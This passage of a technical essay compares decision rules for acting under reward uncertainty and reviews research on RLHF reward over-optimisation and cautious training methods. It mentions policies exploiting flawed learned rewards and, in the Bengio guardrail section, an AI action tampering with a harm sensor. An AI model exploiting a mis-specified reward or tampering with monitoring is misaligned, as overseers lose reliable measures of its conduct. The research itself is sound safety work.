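A developer who can't defend one prior may still be able to rule many out. Γ-minimax takes the worst case only over a set Γ of plausible priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces it to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951. The developer can apply it to values, where it has the same form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion, or to regret.

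Suppose "slightly off" has probability 0.1 and "badly off" has probability $p$, where $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.35. Every average is linear in $p$, so it is enough to check $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.35$.

| Option | Value, $p = 0.05$ | Value, $p = 0.35$ | Regret, $p = 0.05$ | Regret, $p = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 7.70 | −1.30 | 1.10 | 7.10 |
| Limited release | 4.35 | 1.65 | 4.45 | 4.15 |
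| Keep | 0 | 0 | 8.80 | 5.80 |

The limited release is best by both criteria. Its lowest average value, 1.65, is the highest of the three, and its largest average regret, 4.45, is the smallest.

The two versions can lead to different choices because the average of the best available value varies from prior to prior, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains. If $p$ could be as high as 0.6, the limited release's lowest average value would be −0.6, and the value version would select Keep instead. The regret version would still select the limited release, because Keep's largest regret would remain 8.80.

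*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes a rule that combines a set of probabilities with Hurwicz's weights, which it applies to the lowest and highest averages the set allows. With $p$ between 0.05 and 0.35, the developer deploys if the worst-case weight $h$ is below 0.53. With some knowledge of the probabilities, the developer can thus give the worst case much more weight and still deploy.

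The width of the set of priors can depend on what the data leave unresolved rather than on how cautious the evaluator is. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) fixes one prior for whatever the data can inform and allows every prior for the rest. If tests have established a probability of 0.1 for "slightly off" but can't distinguish an accurate reward from a badly off one, the set includes every way of dividing the remaining 0.9 between those two.

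*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the fact that, for such sets, the worst average equals the average of the worst cases. This average is $0.9 \times (-20) + 0.1 \times 2 = -17.8$ for Deploy and −3.3 for the limited release, so the value version chooses Keep. The largest average regrets are 18.1 for Deploy, 4.5 for the limited release and 9.3 for Keep, so the regret version chooses the limited release. The paper favours the regret version because it places the worst case in states where the choice of policy matters.

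This method removes the part of the prior that data can't revise, so there is no need to argue about it. A drawback is that a far-fetched reward counts as much as a plausible one if both fit the data. The timing of the search for the worst prior also matters. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* notes that a rule chosen against the worst prior before the data arrive may differ from a choice made afterwards to minimise the worst average regret.

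### Capping the worst case

Some developers do have a favourite prior and only worry that it could be wrong. They can build the set around it. In an ε-contamination class, every prior has the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon H,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the favourite and $H$ can be any distribution at all. The worst $H$ puts all its weight on the option's worst state, so each option's score is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its ordinary average plus $\varepsilon$ times its lowest value. With the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 as $\pi_0$, the developer deploys if ε is below 0.20, chooses the limited release up to 0.54 and keeps the current system beyond that.

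Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, instead keep only the rules whose worst case is within a given amount of the best achievable worst case, then pick the one with the best average under a guessed prior. In the developer's table, the best achievable worst case is 0, from Keep. A developer who tolerates a loss of 4 can choose the limited release, and one who tolerates 20 can deploy. If the developer can divide the users, tolerating a loss of 10 allows full deployment to three eighths of them and a limited release to the rest, with an average of 6.2.

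Hodges and Lehmann showed that each such cap corresponds to some ε, so the two rules are equivalent. In the table, a cap of 4 gives the same choice as any ε between 0.20 and 0.54. The cap seems the better number to debate in public, because a company's reserves, its insurance or a regulator may well imply a limit on tolerable harm, whereas ε depends on how likely the prior over true rewards is to be worthless, which nobody can observe. Like maximin, though, the cap can rule out an option because of a very improbable case. If a new column gave the limited release a value of −5, that release would violate a cap of 4, however improbable the column.

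Statisticians long thought such rules too messy to compute. Koenker and Gu (2026) compute them with standard optimisation software in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*. They estimate many quantities from one noisy measurement each, with a standard error of 1 and squared error as the loss. In one example, the prior gives each quantity an equal chance of being −2 or 2. The Bayes estimate always lies between −2 and 2, so a measurement of 10 gives an estimate of 2. If the true value is 10, the squared error is about 64, and it grows without limit as the true value moves further away. With ε at 0.2, the largest average squared error falls to about 1.67, compared with 1 for using each measurement as the estimate.

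A cap on the worst case can also leave average performance unchanged. In another example, the quantities must lie between −1 and 1, and the prior puts half its weight on each end. The Bayes rule's largest average error is then about 0.45. No other rule has a smaller maximum, so adding the cap does not change which rule is chosen.

### Caution about the priors themselves

Γ-minimax looks only at the worst prior in the set, even if the evaluator thinks some priors much more credible than others. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, add a second layer of probabilities, $\mu$, over the priors. Their criterion is

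$$\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\Big[\varphi\Big(\sum_s P(s)\,w(c,s)\Big)\Big].$$

One computes the option's average under each prior, transforms it by an increasing function φ, and averages the results across the priors. If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayes criterion with the priors averaged into one. If φ flattens as the average rises, a shortfall under one prior lowers the result more than an equal gain under another raises it. A common choice is $\varphi(x) = -e^{-ax}/a$, where $a$ is the degree of ambiguity aversion.

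Suppose a developer thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. Deploy averages 7.7 in the first case and −1.3 in the second, while the limited release averages 4.35 and 1.65. The overall averages are 3.2 for Deploy and 3.0 for the limited release, so a developer with a linear φ deploys. Once $a$ exceeds about 0.02, the limited release is better. As $a$ grows without limit, the criterion approaches the lowest average in the set. Keep is never the best option here, because the limited release has a positive average under both priors.

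Klibanoff and colleagues find this rule attractive because it separates what people believe from how they feel about not knowing. In the worst-case version, a wide set of priors could reflect poor information, a cautious person or both. In the smooth version, $\mu$ describes the information and φ describes the person's attitude to not knowing, which they treat as a matter of taste, like attitude to risk.

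People investing their own money can choose how much weight to give the worst case according to their own taste, but that doesn't settle whose taste should count when a company decides for millions of users. The second layer, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of $p$, is also open to the objection that led people to use sets of priors. A developer who couldn't justify a single value of $p$ now has to justify giving 0.05 and 0.35 equal chances.

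*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) shows how to infer the range of someone's probabilities from the way they mix bets. Under the smooth model, the inference is very accurate for people with strong ambiguity aversion and less accurate for others. A developer could use such experiments to learn what its reviewers believe and how cautious they are, but the results would not be evidence about the reward.

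### Averaging over the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a rule from finance, needs only one layer of probabilities. It is the average over the worst fraction $t$ of the distribution. At $t = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $t$ approaches zero it approaches the lowest value that has any probability.

Let the probabilities of accurate, slightly off and badly off now be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For both new options, the worst half of the distribution contains both faulty states and 0.3 of the accurate state's 0.8 probability. The worst fifth contains only the faulty states.

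| Option | Whole distribution | Worst half | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 6.2 | 2.4 | −9 |
| Limited release | 3.9 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different option is best in each column. The developer deploys if $t$ is above 0.54 and keeps the current system if $t$ is below 0.22. With the more favourable probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, these limits fall to 0.18 and about 0.05.

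A formula that avoids sorting the states is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_t[w] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - w)_+\big]\Big),$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The best σ is the boundary of the tail. For Deploy and the worst half it is 10, the average shortfall below 10 is $0.1 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 8 = 3.8$, and $10 - 3.8/0.5 = 2.4$.

Value at risk, an older measure, is only the point where the tail begins. The developer in this example is 90% sure that Deploy is worth at least 2, so the value at risk at that level is 2. It would still be 2 if a badly wrong reward did a thousand times as much harm.

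CVaR is also the worst case over all priors that multiply no state's probability by more than $1/t$. Taking the worst fifth allows "badly off" to be up to five times as likely as the developer thinks, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Evidence could therefore help the developer choose $t$. For example, if events that the developer's experts rated at 10% have happened 30% of the time, a factor of three is a reasonable start. But no value of $t$ helps with a state to which the developer gave a probability of zero.

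Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, brought CVaR to learned rewards under the name BROIL. They start from a posterior over rewards, for instance one inferred from demonstrations, and look for the policy that maximises

$$m\,\mathbb{E}[\text{value}] + (1-m)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_t[\text{value}],$$

where $m$ is the weight on the ordinary average. In the example with the worst fifth, the developer deploys if $m$ is above 0.79 and chooses the limited release down to 0.11. BROIL describes policies by their visit frequencies, as Regan and Boutilier did, but the result is a linear programme, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A laptop handled thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds.

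In the first of two experiments, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its uncertain cost has a longer tail as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible rewards and took the worst 1%. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced anything. The fully cautious policy sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Policies in between had a slightly lower average value and a much better tail.

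The second experiment used a small grid with red and white cells of unknown cost and an exit in one corner. A single demonstration crossed white cells to the exit but did not show what to do from the far corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL, using the worst 5% of 2,000 sampled rewards, with a maximin method and a method that ignores risk. Both of the other methods were also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour, so their policies often wandered instead of leaving. BROIL performed better both on average and in the tail.

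This comparison favours BROIL, because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, with no separate true reward. As with maximin, what counts as cautious depends on the baseline, and two fully cautious versions of BROIL took different paths. The version that measured value directly took a shortcut through one red cell, since white cells might carry a penalty too, while the version that measured value relative to the demonstrator avoided red altogether.

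Javed and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement and unknown environments. At each training step, their algorithm gives extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area, using a reward learned from three comparisons between demonstrations. It collected 8.4 pieces on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border area, while a policy trained on the mean of the same posterior collected 1.6 and spent 1.2 steps there. In an Atari boxing game, their algorithm scored 23.9, and none of five other methods scored above 1.7.

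These are large gains over averaging, and unlike the earlier results, they were measured with a true reward. But Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of $m$ in each task, which was 0.8 for the rubbish and 0.3 for the boxing. In a third task, with a robot arm, they used 0.15. A developer has no true reward for finding the best value, and the experiments don't suggest a single value to copy. In a navigation task, training with full caution ($m = 0$) was unstable, and the resulting policy had both a lower average and a worse tail than the one for $m = 0.2$.

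### An adversary who has to pay

For a language model, developers can get a rough substitute for a posterior by fitting several reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points. Such a group is called an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single score should replace the ensemble's many scores for an answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of scores $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays for the change in proportion to its KL distance from $p$:

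$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each score's probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and then divides by $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL distance from $Q$ to $Q^*$ shows that, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z.$$

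A KL distance is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore does best with $Q = Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic rule. A larger β penalizes the adversary more for changing the probabilities, so the score approaches the mean as β grows and the ensemble's minimum as β approaches zero. Applied to the developer's table with the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the rule chooses Deploy when β is above about 7.9, the limited release when β is between about 1.0 and 7.9, and Keep when β is below about 1.0. β is in the same unit as the values, so if the whole table is multiplied by ten, β must be too for the choices to stay the same.

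If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rule is exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Developers had already used penalties of this kind, with a coefficient they tuned freely. For other distributions, the penalty is only an approximation and can be very inaccurate. For example, if eight members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71.

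| β | Entropic rule | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the approximation is far below −1, the lowest score from any member, so no weighting of the ten members could produce it.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an ensemble of eight high and two low scores. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. This reason is fair in general, but an eight-to-two split is what one would expect when two members have detected a fault that the rest have missed.

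They also propose setting β equal to the coefficient that already penalises drift from the base model in the training objective. They say that they do this for simplicity and that the two play different roles. Linking them makes some sense, since errors in the reward matter more when the policy can drift further. But the coefficient gives no information about how wrong the reward might be. The rule also relies on the members disagreeing where the reward is unreliable. If all ten members give the same wrong score, no choice of β lowers it.

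Reversing the signs in the same algebra gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the scores of uncertain answers instead of lowering them. Hahami and colleagues derive this version by instead treating the policy as the result of Bayesian inference about which answers are optimal. So the evidence doesn't even determine the direction of the correction.

Applying caution to each answer separately also fails to credit hedging between answers. If the earlier rewards A and B are equally likely and β is 1, the entropic rule scores the short and the long careful answer 1.57 each. A coin toss between them therefore also scores 1.57, even though it averages 2 under both A and B. BROIL would score it 2 because it measures risk for the whole policy.

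The entropic rule has the same form as smooth ambiguity with an exponential φ, where $1/a$ replaces β. But smooth ambiguity applies the formula to an option's averages under different priors. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies people who distrust both the probability models they hold and the weights they put on those models, with a separate penalty for each kind of distrust. Hashidate proves that a single entropic formula describes such a person only if the two penalties are equal. In that case one can average the models into one distribution and apply the rule once.

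If the penalties differ, a person's caution varies with how much of an option's variance comes from disagreement among the models, so both penalties can be worked out from the person's choices. A company could in principle use its past launches to work out how cautious it has been about each kind of doubt. This would help it stay consistent, but it wouldn't show that the company had been cautious enough.

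### Ignoring theories that have lost their weight

A different way to soften the worst case is to drop the states that the evidence has made implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, do this for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep the $n$-th one if

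$$P(n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(m \mid D),$$

that is, if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

The developer can apply this idea to the table. With posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the shares are 1, about 0.082 and 0.02. If α is 0.05, the "badly off" column drops out, and the developer chooses the limited release by maximin over the other two. If α is at most 0.02, all the columns stay and the developer chooses Keep. If α is above 0.082, only "accurate" remains and the developer deploys.

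Unlike the other parameters, α has a theorem for setting it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory stays in the set forever, and the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which doesn't rise on average because the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. The chance that such a price ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise one could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that price. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. This bound is greater than α, and the sum on the right of the inequality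 is at most one, so the theory stays in the set.

The theorem covers cases that more data can't resolve. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so the data doesn't favor either one. If α is small enough, the set very probably keeps both, so the guardrail can block an action that would be the first to tamper with the sensor.

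The guarantee requires a very small α. A developer who gave "badly off" a prior of 0.02 and accepts a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05) needs an α below 0.001. With thousands of candidate rewards, the limit is far lower because each has only a tiny prior. The limit depends on the prior as well as δ, so a developer who distrusts the prior has to distrust the guarantee too. If the true reward has a prior of zero, there is no guarantee.

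Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten levers, in which the player dies if a single reward exceeds a threshold. Each lever has ten known features, and a theory specifies which of the ten affect the mean reward, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it blocked little and the player often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the extremely cautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues list preventing excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

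## What caution costs and gains in trained systems

The criteria described so far are mostly for choosing between existing systems. A developer can also build caution into training, so that the policy depends less on errors in the learned reward. Since 2023, several groups have measured how this affects the policy, most using a larger reward model or a language-model judge in place of the true reward, much as Gao and colleagues did.

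### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimised policies against the combined scores of an ensemble. If $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are the scores that its $k$ members give to one answer, the combinations they tried were

$$\frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac1k\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

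Taking the mean score from an ensemble of reward models isn't cautious, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the mean. With the minimum, a single low score gives the answer a low reward. The variance penalty, which approximates the entropic rule, lowers an answer's reward when the models' scores differ.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million parameters. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels because human raters disagree with each other at about that rate.

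With best-of-$n$ sampling and $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. Taking the ensemble's mean also raised the score, so part of the benefit came from averaging out the members' separate errors rather than from caution. Caution made a visible difference when the labels were noisy, since the mean then over-optimised while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

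Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also prevented much of the real improvement. In this setting, the ensemble was worthwhile because it let the policy move further from its starting point.

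This works only if the ensemble's members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined that condition in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and found faults that no ensemble prevented, because every member scored them too high. Members built on separately pretrained models did better than members that shared one pretrained model, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, but they still had errors in common. In the terms used earlier, an ensemble is an uncertainty set of five rewards, which may cover only a small part of the range of rewards that fit the comparisons.

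### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Instead of hoping that some member gives a low score, one can search for the lowest score the comparisons allow. This is the idea in Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They start from an ordinary reward model and adjust it to solve

$$\min_r \; \big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + c\,L(r).$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the average score reward $r$ gives to the answers of policy $\pi$. The policy $\pi_r$ draws 64 answers and keeps the one $r$ scores highest, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ imitates the answers in the training data, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the raters' choices. At each step the algorithm finds the answer the current reward scores highest and lowers its score relative to an ordinary answer. The last term penalizes this change when it would contradict the comparisons. The reward therefore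 keeps high scores that the data support well but tends to lose those that rest on extrapolation.

Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person.

| Reward used in reinforcement learning | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
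| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to a collapse. Training on the pessimistic reward did not, even though the policy moved about ten times as far from its starting point as under the usual penalty. This is strong evidence that the pessimistic reward resists over-optimisation, but it gives developers little reason to switch, because the ordinary reward with an ordinary penalty scored only 0.6 points lower. Using both safeguards together was worse than using either one, so a developer who adds precautions because each seems harmless can lose performance by duplicating protection that is already in place.

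The advantage was clearer on a second task, in which models continued film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the comparisons also judged the results, so the true reward was known exactly. The pessimistic reward reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best other method.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on the comparisons. The trained policy implies a reward for each answer, which is higher the more training has raised that answer's probability. DPO over-optimises too, and stopping early is not a simple fix. In experiments reported in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), stopping when the error on held-out comparisons was lowest produced a worse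 policy than training for longer.

Their remedy is to divide the comparisons into $L$ parts, train one policy on each, and combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each answer. Suppose one policy gives three answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. (The full method first puts the policies on a common scale.) The second answer ends up well ahead because both policies give it a fairly high probability, while the answers that only one policy rates highly end up at 0.2.

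Adding up the minima over all possible answers is infeasible, but sampling makes it unnecessary. One draws an answer from any member and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the member it was drawn from. This takes two draws on average in the example, and more when the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could respond "I don't know" when too many draws are rejected. In their main experiments, they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum for each word fragment instead of each whole answer.

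After a few passes through the data, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell, while the combined policy's levelled off. At each method's best point, the combined policy won 76.1% of comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two rival cautious methods won 70.7% and 82.8% on the same models.

Caution can go wrong when it relies on a poor measure of what is familiar. The rival methods treat an answer as well covered by the data if the starting model gives it often, although the comparisons may involve answers from other models. In a small simulation with three options, the best option made up 93% of the draws for the training comparisons, but the starting model hardly ever chose it. One rival method therefore treated the best option as poorly covered and chose a worse one. The combined policy found the best option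 because its members were trained on many comparisons that included it.

Caution here leaves less data for each member, which gets only a share $1/L$ of the comparisons. Two or three members were enough on the language models, and adding more made the Mistral policy worse. Barla and colleagues also prove that with enough members the method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, provided the possible prompts and answers are few enough to list. But for one prompt with 20 possible answers and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires 32 members, while three did best in their own simulation with 20 answers. The guarantee therefore applies to versions of the method with many more members than the ones that performed well.

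### The same uncertainty under two criteria

These methods all guard against low value, as maximin does, without comparing the result to what a better-informed developer could have achieved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares that approach with minimax regret on the same uncertainty set, so it is the most direct test of the two criteria on a learned reward.

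Take one prompt with $n$ possible answers, and let $\hat r_i$ be the learned score of answer $i$. The uncertainty set contains every list of true scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ for which

$$\sum_{i} |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta.$$

The budget $\delta$ is the total error that an imagined adversary may spread over the answers. Wang and colleagues start with a more general set, made up of probability distributions over rewards, because users want different things. They measure the distance between two distributions by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance in their title). But a policy's average value depends only on the mean reward, so the general set reduces to the simpler set of rewards whose total error is at most $\delta$.

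Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $i$. An adversary who wants to lower the policy's value should spend the whole budget on the answer that the policy gives most often. The robust-value rule therefore solves

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

An adversary who wants to raise regret has to make some alternative look better than the policy. Suppose the alternative is always to give answer $i$. Raising the score of $i$ by one unit helps the alternative by 1 and the policy by $\pi_i$, so the gap grows by $1-\pi_i$. Lowering the score of another answer $j$ by one unit widens the gap by only $\pi_j$, which can't exceed $1-\pi_i$ because the probabilities add up to one. The adversary may as well spend everything on raising $i$, and the largest regret is

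$$\max_i \Big\{ \hat r_i - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j + \delta\,(1-\pi_i) \Big\}.$$

The most threatening answer is thus one with a high learned score that the policy seldom gives.

The policy with the smallest largest regret has a neat form. Think of $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ as the exposed part of an answer's score, which shrinks as the policy gives the answer more often. Choose a level $t$ and give each answer just enough probability to bring its exposed part down to $t$:

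$$\pi_i = \frac{(\hat r_i - t)_+}{\delta}.$$

Any probability left over goes to the top-scoring answer. Engineers call this kind of solution water-filling, after the way water settles at one level in a basin with an uneven floor. A lower level gives more protection but moves probability towards answers with lower learned scores. Lowering the level is worthwhile until the probability runs out, or until the shortfalls from the top score, summed over the answers above the level, exceed $\delta$.

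Suppose the learned scores are 3, 2 and 0 and the budget is 2. At $t = 1.5$ the first answer needs a probability of $1.5/2 = 0.75$ and the second needs $0.5/2 = 0.25$. These add up to 1, so the third answer gets none. The robust-value rule instead gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each.

| Policy | Probabilities | Learned score | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
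| Always the top answer | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Robust value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rule necessarily does best on its own criterion. Surprisingly, the robust-value rule has a larger maximum regret than a policy that ignores the uncertainty. If the first answer is worth 5, always giving it earns 5, while splitting evenly, as the robust-value rule does, earns 3.5. This case does not affect the rule's choice because 3.5 is not a low value.

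The two rules also respond differently to the budget $\delta$. When $\delta$ is below 1, both always give the top answer. Just above 1, the value rule jumps to an even split, while the regret rule changes gradually and still gives the top answer 62.5% of the time at $\delta = 4$. As the budget grows without limit, both rules spread their probability evenly over every possible answer, so extreme caution would make a language model produce gibberish. This happens because the rules allow the same error on every answer, whether or not raters saw anything like it.

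### From three answers to a language model

Nobody can list all the answers a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues turned the regret rule into a bonus on sampled answers. They built it on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws a group of answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Under the regret rule, answer $i$ gets the learned score plus

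$$\delta\,\sigma_i, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i \propto e^{(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i)/\tau}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the whole bonus goes to the most exposed answer in the group. A higher temperature spreads the bonus across more answers, which is safer when the group has only 16 answers and may not include the most exposed answer overall.

In the best-performing version the budget grew in proportion to the policy's KL distance from its starting point. This has some theoretical support. If $h$ is the size of the learned reward's error on an answer, then for any $\lambda > 0$

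$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

The last term depends only on the starting policy $\pi_0$, so the bound on the average error rises in step with the KL distance.

A further adjustment makes the algorithm follow the theory less closely. Any one long answer has a tiny probability, so the algorithm uses each answer's share of the group's total probability instead. It also rescales the budget as if all possible answers were about equally likely, which is far from true for a language model.

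The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the learned reward model had 184 million parameters. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the learned reward agreed with it on 85.7% of held-out pairs. No method used a KL penalty. Each score is the gain over the starting policy, measured by the larger reward model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest true gain | KL distance at that point |
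|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Robust regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 33 |

PPO is an older standard algorithm that trains an extra network to predict scores. Neither it nor GRPO had any special safeguard here beyond a limit on the size of each update. Except for the best version of the regret method, every safeguard in the comparison peaked below both of them, including two that the table leaves out. The ensembles' poor results are hard to compare with the gains that Coste and colleagues found, because the ensembles here consisted of five small models and were compared with a single larger one.

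The evidence that the regret method beats the value method is stronger than the evidence that it beats GRPO, which uses no caution. Wang and colleagues tuned the regret method's temperature and budget growth rate over a grid of 20 combinations, whereas the value method had a fixed budget. The closest match to the value method is the version of the regret method that gives its whole bonus to one answer, apparently also with a fixed budget. It gained 1.17, well above the value method's 0.79 but less than GRPO, so the evidence for a lead over GRPO comes from the tuned version.

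That tuning relied on the larger reward model, which also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fit the learned reward and identified each method's peak. A real project would not have such a model. It could pay people to judge a validation set, but it could not count on stopping at the peak. For a developer who may overshoot, a method with a lower peak and a gentler decline could be better, which comparing peaks alone would not show. A small policy writing short answers for another reward model also differs greatly from a deployed assistant talking to people.

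Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other learned rewards. The methods performed similarly with a reward that agreed with the larger model on 95.2% of pairs, because there was little error to guard against. Over-optimisation was more severe for every method when agreement was only 73.6%. They conclude that regret-based caution helps most when a learned reward is informative but clearly imperfect.

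### If the learned ranking is right, or wrong

Wang and colleagues also prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the value rule whenever the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, however wrong its scores are otherwise. Their proof shows that the regret rule gives at least as much probability as the value rule to the top answer, to the top two together, to the top three together, and so on. In the example, these totals are 0.75, 1 and 1 for the regret rule and 0.5, 1 and 1 for the value rule. The regret rule's expected reward is therefore at least as high under any true reward with the same ranking.

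This is a fair explanation of the gap between the two methods, but an odd argument for caution. If the ranking is right, always giving the top-ranked answer beats both rules. The theorem applies exactly where caution only worsens results, and it shows that the regret rule worsens them less than the other rule does.

When the learned ranking is wrong, the order of the policies can reverse. Suppose the first answer was overrated by 2, so that the true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The value rule then earns 1.5, the regret rule 1.25 and the top-answer policy 1. In this example, the gap between the two rules is a quarter of the true difference between the first two answers, and the regret rule is ahead only when the first answer is truly better. The choice between the rules depends on how far the developer trusts the learned reward to correctly order the answers it scores highest. Held-out accuracy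 is a poor guide to this because it mostly reflects ordinary answers.

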